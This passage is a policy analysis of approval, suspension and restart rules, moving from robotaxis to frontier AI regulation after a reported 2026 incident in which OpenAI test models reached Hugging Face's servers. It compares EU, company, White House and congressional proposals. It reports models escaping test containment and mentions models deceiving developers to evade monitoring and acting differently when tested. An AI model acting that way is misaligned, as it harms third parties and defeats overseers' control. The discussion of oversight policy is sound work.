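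The more serious objection is that the fleet fails this test although it saves 500 lives a year. Koopman accepts that meeting every condition may save fewer lives at first, but expects the numbers to improve. That is a reasonable answer for the school bus fault, which the company can probably fix in weeks, but a poor one for the danger to cyclists if nobody knows how to protect them. Refusing to allow the fleet would then lead to about 100 deaths for every cyclist it spared.

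### Rules for stopping and restarting

A regulator can't rely on approval tests to decide what to do right after a failure. When approving a self-driving system, an official judges whether it is safe enough overall, and the company has to supply the proof. After a failure, the official must decide whether to suspend the system or let the cars keep driving during the investigation, usually with very little evidence.

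The imaginary fleet shows why a regulator needs more than one test. If the regulator looks only at total deaths, the school bus fault will never justify action. If any failed condition means withdrawing approval, the regulator must take every car off the road, and about 42 more people would die in a month, compared with the expected 0.02 children the fault would kill in that time. A much better order would make the company route its cars away from streets where school buses are operating. People would still travel in the safer cars, so the region would keep nearly all of the benefit.

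California's rules now allow this kind of order. Under Article 3.8, the department can restrict a fleet immediately if it poses an "imminent hazard", which Article 3.7 defines as a condition with "a substantial likelihood that a severe injury" may occur before officials can finish investigating. The department used the same phrase when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026. It does not have to show that human drivers would do better. The company can request a hearing within five days, and the department must hold it within 21 days of the request, but the order stays in force until then. It is debatable whether the school bus fault would qualify, since the chance of a child's death during a month's investigation is about 1.7%. The department could also use a slower procedure with 30 days' notice.

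Regulators do better to write such rules before an incident. After one, the company will cite its average record while its critics point to the victim, so any standard the regulator announces will look like a concession to one side. Cruise, for example, lost its permits before it learned what it would have to do to regain them.

California's rules are weaker on restarting. The department must lift an order once it is satisfied that the company has dealt with the problem, but the rules don't specify what evidence it needs. If two updates have failed to fix a fault, another explanation from the company is not enough. Suppose engineers find that the cars miss one stopped school bus in 100 when the bus is on a bend. The regulator could require 3,000 varied tests on bends, on a track and in realistic simulation, without a failure. That would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate in such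 tests was below one in 1,000. The company would know what standard it had to meet, and parents could see why the cars were coming back.

A company might avoid triggering such a rule by describing each recurrence as a new fault or by not reporting it. California partly guards against this by letting police officers send a formal notice when an automated vehicle commits a moving violation, so the department no longer has to rely only on company reports. Regulators cannot list every strange failure in advance, but they can commit to general triggers, such as a dangerous fault that returns after a repair or a serious crash that a company conceals. They can also set a date for reviewing each order so that a temporary suspension does not become a permanent ban through neglect.

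## Approval rules for frontier AI after the Hugging Face incident

Rules for suspension and return would have been useful in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing gained access to servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. California could stop Cruise because Cruise needed permits. OpenAI needed no federal permit for its models, so American officials had no permit to suspend.

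### The response to the incident

OpenAI reviewed the incident. The Senate, the Federal Trade Commission and state officials made their own inquiries, and the EU AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose AI in Europe, requested information. Cruise's case shows why a company's own review is not enough.

*AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a House bill, sponsored by Democrat Ted Lieu, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) links the bill directly to the incident. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and many others wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, arguing that voluntary transparency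 goes only as far as companies allow (ARI, 2026).

The incident matters just as much whether it did a little damage or a lot, because the model reached another company's servers during a test and so got past whatever was supposed to contain it. Other copies of the model would presumably do the same in the same conditions. Since the model was still being tested, a rule that applies only when a company releases a model would have come too late.

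### No human driver to compare with

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. There is no obvious baseline for judging whether deploying such a model lowers overall risk. A robotaxi replaces a human driver on the same road, but a frontier model might replace a search engine, a junior programmer, an older model or nothing at all, depending on who is using it.

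A company can also choose its rivals' models as the baseline. If attackers can already get similar help elsewhere, one more model adds little risk. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That is reasonable for one company on one occasion. But if five companies each add little to the risk from the other four, all five can pass while the total becomes dangerous, much as a chemical plant could be dangerous even if its operator judged each of 50 hazards acceptable.

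The benefits and harms also differ in kind. A model's benefits include faster research, cheaper software and saved time, so the objection to letting many small benefits outweigh a death applies here. It doesn't apply when a car prevents some deaths and causes others. The model's benefits also go mainly to users and shareholders, while a catastrophe could also kill people who had never used it, who are in the same position as Goodall's pedestrians.

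A third difficulty is how the law defines a catastrophe. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the state laws require the harm to come from a "single incident", a condition that a June 2026 federal draft left out. If chatbots raised suicides by 1% among a billion users, about 900 more people would die each year, but no single incident would approach the threshold. A company could therefore comply fully with such a law while causing more deaths than the law requires for a catastrophe.

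### A small chance of ten million deaths

Suppose a model saves 2,000 lives a year by improving medical care, and causes 200 deaths through bad advice and small accidents. On that record it saves 1,800 lives a year. Now suppose that it also carries some yearly chance, *p*, of a disaster that kills ten million people. The expected number of lives it saves each year is

*1,800 − 10,000,000 × p*

which is negative once *p* is greater than about 1 in 5,600.

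| Yearly chance of the disaster | Expected deaths from it per year | Expected lives saved overall | Chance of ten years without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 1,700 | 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | −8,200 | 99% |

The expected harm from the model in the last row far outweighs its benefits, yet after ten years it would almost certainly have the same record as the other two. Showing with 95% confidence that its yearly chance of disaster is below 1 in 5,600 would take about 16,600 years of operation without one. This is the same calculation that gave 224 million miles for Waymo, with years in place of miles.

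Waymo can gather safety evidence faster by running thousands of cars at once, because most crashes depend on local events and each car meets different ones. A billion people using an AI model don't provide a billion independent tests for a disaster of this kind, because every copy has the same weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. A common-cause failure might appear in no copy for years and then in all of them together.

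A calculation that includes speculative catastrophes has to include speculative rescues too. If the model also had a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of preventing a disaster that would otherwise kill ten million people, for example by helping to stop a pandemic, the two chances would cancel out and the balance would return to 1,800 lives saved. But the result depends almost entirely on these two chances, which nobody can measure, and hardly at all on the 1,800 lives, which researchers could in principle count.

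### Europe's code and the companies' own frameworks

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is the most developed set of acceptance rules in force. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show another way that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers four risks in particular: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

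For each risk, a company must define measurable tiers, mainly by what the model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The company then decides which tiers are acceptable, tests the model, adds a safety margin for what the tests might have missed, and justifies its conclusion in a report to the AI Office. It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must strengthen its safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it. The acceptance criteria cover only risk, so a company can't offset a dangerous capability with evidence that the model is good at medicine.

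The weakness is that each company sets its own risk limit and also judges whether its model stays within it. Two companies with equally dangerous models could reach different answers by defining their risk tiers differently. The AI Office can question a company's reasoning, and the AI Act allows the European Commission to demand that a company restrict or recall a model, but the code sets no maximum probability of disaster that applies to every company.

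American companies had written similar frameworks before any law required them. OpenAI's 2025 version defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, a far higher threshold than California's 50 people. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. The Hugging Face incident suggests that the requirement for safeguards during development should begin earlier. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) gives more consideration to benefits, which the company weighs against the remaining risk when it decides whether to release a model. This comes closest to a net-safety test, but it leaves the judgment to the company that profits from the release.

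SB 53 turned these promises into legal duties. Anthropic endorsed the law and wrote that it would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". Companies must publish a framework and face fines if they break it. This is better than a promise nobody can enforce, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a framework with fewer commitments is harder to break.

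### The White House accord

The federal government has so far relied on agreements. President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on June 2. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that developers of the most advanced models are to give the government access to their models under a voluntary framework, and that the order expressly rules out a compulsory licence. Some officials had earlier spoken of an "FDA for AI".

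SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord in September. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). In October the government's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

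The accord had no dates until December. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, Stan (2026) describes what each company has now agreed to do.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
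| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These steps are quick, which matters when legislation is slow, and an internal monitoring team might catch a model misbehaving during a test. But the auditors have no deadline to finish. They also have to start before the companies must have the minimum standards in place, so at first it may be unclear what they are auditing against. None of the five commitments sets a limit on acceptable risk, and a company would not break any law by missing the deadlines.

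### Three bills with the power to block

Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI proposals in Congress in September in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another, which would require companies to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block a model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests.

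By early December, three House and Senate proposals had gone further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3 (Targeted News Service). It would require companies to obtain a licence before releasing an advanced model, with testing done by independent organisations. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), the senator had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas, and cited social media as an example of what happens when companies regulate themselves. Hashim and colleagues write that licensing would in effect formalise the administration's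 current approach. The June order rules out a compulsory licence, so this can only be true of what companies do in practice. A company might well wait for government approval before a release even though no law requires it.

The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is still a discussion draft. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body, could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain meaningful human oversight. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

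That last provision would cover a case like Hugging Face's, and the sponsors seem to have had that case in mind. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". The outline adds civil penalties and an emergency power for serious and immediate dangers. The emergency power would begin almost at once, but most of the other provisions would take 18 months to begin.

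Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act prescribes the least. It relies on independent evaluators and has no binding federal safety standards. The original version, which Trahan wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte, applied to any developer that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Its duties grew with the size of the company, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Every covered developer had to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Those with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years also needed a published safety framework and an annual independent audit. Obernolte has not put his name to the revised bill.

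### Anthropic's court test

Anthropic had been circulating a bill of its own, which *Politico* published in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. To block a model, the Commerce Department would need to persuade a federal court, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

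Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the evaluators who had examined the model, and that it would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public. The draft is therefore the only American proposal here that explicitly takes benefits into account.

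Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. A defender could answer that the court would reach this step only after finding an imminent risk of catastrophe, so it would already know about that harm. That answer is partly right, but a judge told to weigh one side may give that side too much weight.

The word "imminent" is a bigger problem. The worst model in the example above has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing ten million people. Its chance of doing so in the next month is about 1 in 12,000, which few judges would call imminent. The court would probably have to leave it on the market, although its expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year. A model almost certain to injure 51 people next week could meet the test. The draft is designed for emergencies and deals badly with a small, lasting chance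 of a very large loss, the kind of risk that distinguishes frontier AI from cars.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the draft put some of the company's published ideas into legislative language but left out some of what it wanted. The company also promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that a company that circulates a bill is telling legislators what it is asking for. Hashim also quotes Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic is more afraid that the government will enforce rules against Anthropic than that the government will be unable to enforce rules against everyone. Hashim describes the company as the target of a capricious executive branch. If so, it is understandable that Anthropic wants a judge between itself and the government, and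 other companies could have the same fear under a later administration.

### Who has to prove what

The entries for the three bills follow from the structure that Hashim and colleagues describe. Hashim and colleagues don't mention any of the bills explicitly weighing benefits, though an official deciding whether a danger is "unacceptable" may well consider what the public would lose if approval were refused.

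| Rule | Who decides | Main evidence | Who has to prove the case | Do benefits count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | The company, supervised by the AI Office | The company's tests, measured against its own tiers | The company | Not in the acceptance criteria |
| Company frameworks | The company | Its own tests of capabilities and safeguards | Staff, to the company's leaders | In some |
| White House accord | The company | Internal monitoring and an external audit | Nobody | No rule |
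| MONITOR Act | The new regulator | Independent evaluations | The company | No explicit test |
| SAFE AI draft | The Commerce Secretary | Tests by government evaluators | The company for the standards, the government for an emergency order | No explicit test |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | The company, unless the government blocks the model | Independent evaluations | The government | No explicit test |
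| Anthropic's draft | A federal court | The Commerce Department's case | The government | Yes, as harm from blocking |

Because the evidence is weak, lawmakers decide most of the hard cases when they choose which side bears the burden of proof. In the example, nobody could prove whether the yearly chance of disaster was above or below 1 in 5,600, so a company required to prove safety would lose, as would a government required to prove danger.

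### Approving models on their net benefit

A model would pass a net-benefit test if its expected benefits exceeded its expected harms. The test is appealing because it counts the statistical victims of refusing approval, such as patients who die waiting for a treatment that the model would have found.

The test doesn't currently work for catastrophic risk. An official who thought the chance of disaster was 1 in 10,000 would approve the model in the example, while one who thought it was 1 in 1,000 would refuse it, and both could defend their guess. A company would hire experts who favoured the lower estimate. The test would also be hard to defend as legitimate, because it lets a large benefit to users outweigh a risk to people who never agreed to bear it.

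Approving a model because it lowers overall risk works better for ordinary harms, once the model has passed a separate test for catastrophes. For example, a regulator could compare two versions of a chatbot for errors in medical advice and let the better one replace the worse, even if the better one sometimes made strange new mistakes. Both versions do the same job, so the older one provides a baseline.

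### A fixed limit on catastrophic risk

A regulator could instead set a maximum allowable chance of catastrophe, regardless of the benefits. Britain's HSE sets limits on individual risk, which would be the wrong kind of limit here. A 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of ten million deaths, spread across eight billion people, gives each person a yearly risk of about 1.25 in a million. That is very close to HSE's "broadly acceptable" region, even though the expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year.

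Another HSE limit fits better. For a single major industrial site, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. California's lawmakers chose the same number of victims but gave no probability. A legislature could set one for frontier AI, perhaps with a much stricter figure for disasters that would kill millions. Such a limit would have a strong claim to legitimacy because elected representatives, rather than each company, would have openly decided how much risk the public should bear. It would be less legitimate abroad because, as with RotaShield, an American decision would affect people in countries whose governments had no part in it.

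Nobody can measure a model's chance of causing a disaster, so a regulator has to turn a fixed limit on that chance into a list of capabilities and safeguards to check. For example, it might require that its experts fail to get past the model's protections against weapons questions within a set number of weeks, or that the model cannot leave its test environment while they are watching. These rules are workable because a company can run the tests before release. Whether passing them corresponds to a 1 in 5,000 chance of disaster is a matter of judgement, and the regulator should publish its reasoning so that others can challenge it.

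### Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, a company gives a model to a few vetted users first and widens access as the evidence improves. The June executive order takes a similar approach. Its voluntary framework includes access for selected partners who protect critical infrastructure, so they can use the model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have access to the model.

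Staged release is good at revealing common failures but bad at revealing misuse. If a model gives dangerous medical advice once in 10,000 conversations, even a small first group will probably encounter the problem within days. But suppose one user in 100,000 would try to use the model for a serious attack. An unvetted group of 10,000 early users would include 0.1 such people on average, and vetting would lower the number further. Among 500 million users, there would be about 5,000. A first stage without attacks therefore provides almost no evidence about how much misuse will follow full release.

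To reverse a stage, a company must also still control the model. It can switch off a model within hours if the model runs on its own computers. Once it has published the weights, anyone may have a copy, and recalling the model would be even harder than removing a Fidelis lead. Publishing the weights should therefore count as a separate, final stage that needs stronger evidence.

The first stage has to begin inside the company, because OpenAI was testing its models when they reached Hugging Face's servers. A sensible sequence would be containment, testing, internal use, and then use by outsiders. Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI draft, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, clearly requires testing before internal use. Even that requirement would apply too late unless the draft's standards also cover how companies run the tests.

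### Rules for suspending a model and letting it return

Preset rules for suspension avoid part of the measurement problem. A regulator doesn't need to know the chance of a catastrophe to see that a model has entered another company's systems. The law could automatically suspend the activity concerned after such an entry, a recurring fault or a concealed incident.

The regulator's order should cover only the fault, as California's did when it kept Waymo on city streets. After an incident during testing, the regulator might stop that kind of test but allow the public to keep using existing models, unless they shared the fault. Withdrawing a widely used model would leave hospitals and businesses without a tool they depend on, and some users might suffer, as users of recalled breathing machines did.

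The rules should also set conditions for returning a system to service. They could require the company to explain the cause, let outside testers try to reproduce the event in a sealed copy of the original environment, and show that the new containment holds in several thousand varied attempts.

The SAFE AI draft and Anthropic's draft could be combined in a compromise on emergency orders. The government could issue an order that took effect immediately, and a court would have to review it within about three weeks, the time California allows for a robotaxi company's hearing. This would protect the public during the dispute and stop an order issued out of a grudge from outlasting the review. Under Anthropic's draft, the model keeps running until the government wins its case, which leaves the public unprotected in the meantime if the danger really is imminent.

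However, suspension rules cannot be the only protection, because they depend on a warning. Regulators were able to react to smaller harms from RotaShield, Cruise and Waymo, but a catastrophic fault in a frontier model might not become clear until it causes a catastrophe.

### The cost of delay

Opponents of licensing say it would keep useful models from people who need them. In the example, a year's delay results in 1,800 more deaths if there is no disaster. Opponents add that a licence would not bind foreign developers, and that a defender who has to wait for approval may face an attacker who does not.

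The loss of life from a delay is serious and should be compared with what the delay could gain. Suppose a year of further work would cut the yearly chance of disaster to a tenth, and consider the ten years from today. If the yearly chance is now 1 in 1,000, releasing the model at once would lose an expected 82,000 lives, while waiting a year would save 7,200. If the chance is only 1 in 100,000, releasing it at once would save an expected 17,000 lives and waiting would save about 16,100. Waiting would therefore save about 89,000 more lives than immediate release at the higher risk, but about 900 fewer at the lower risk. Waiting has the better expected result if there is more than about a 1% chance that the higher figure is right.

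That result depends on the year's work making the model safer. A licence office with too few engineers could delay the model without reducing its risk, in which case the opponents would be right. Congress could limit this problem by setting deadlines for decisions and requiring licences only for the few most capable models. It could also borrow the FDA's predetermined change control plans for small updates. The point about foreign developers is a good reason to seek international agreement but a weaker reason to let domestic models run without containment, since OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face without help from a foreign rival.

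Most of the SAFE AI draft would not take effect until 18 months after it became law, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the draft's biggest problem. By then companies would probably be selling quite different models. The emergency power partly makes up for this delay.

### Capture by the companies

Industry could also shape the rules to suit itself. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state bills with the EU's rules and company frameworks, and finds that the laws that passed mirror existing industry practice. Legislators may have copied these practices partly because they were sensible, but the laws still mostly confirm the companies' own view of what is safe enough.

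Auditors are the easiest to capture. Anthropic's draft allows a company to pay its evaluator as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result, and evaluators can certify themselves. According to Hashim, Charlie Bullock of the institute LawAI predicts that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The fee rule doesn't prevent this, because a company can pay a strict evaluator in full and then hire a different one the next year. The draft's duty to report an imminent risk within 72 hours would help only if the evaluator looked hard enough to find the risk.

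Licensing evaluators would partly solve the problem, but it would be better if companies didn't choose their own evaluators. The regulator could assign one to each company and pay the fee from a levy on all of them, much as a tax on each vaccine dose funds compensation for vaccine injuries. Government evaluators, as in the SAFE AI draft, avoid the problem of fees, but people who work inside a company every day may adopt its views or hope for a job there. Rotating them and publishing their findings, with dangerous details removed, would reduce these risks.

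Officials can also misuse these powers. A government that licenses models could hold up a company it dislikes or demand favours in return for approval. The usual protections are published standards, written reasons and a quick appeal, and they apply to MONITOR's licence as much as to an emergency order. They would also make the present arrangement more legitimate. Six companies and a task force now agree on dates, and no legislature has voted on any part of the arrangement.

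### Weak tests

Some critics doubt that anyone can yet test a frontier model well enough to justify a decision either way. Their doubt is reasonable, because a model that passes 3,000 varied tests, as in the school bus example, could still have a failure rate of nearly 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a model that answered a billion requests a day would fail almost a million times. Most of those failures would be trivial, but the tests cannot show that all of them would be.

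Models may also behave differently when tested. The state laws that FPF describes define a critical safety incident to include a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring. The June federal draft left this out. Later bills should include it, because a model that deceives its testers undermines the evidence behind every rule in the table above.

Weak tests are a reason to treat a pass with caution and a failure as decisive, because one clear failure shows that a model can do something dangerous, while no number of passes proves that it can't. They are a poor reason to have no rules, since the company would then rely on the same tests to release the model. Regulators can also require protections that work even if the tests miss something, such as sealed test environments, monitoring by a separate team, and a tested way to shut the model down. These protections would be worth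 having whether the chance of disaster was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, and an inspector can check today whether a company has them.
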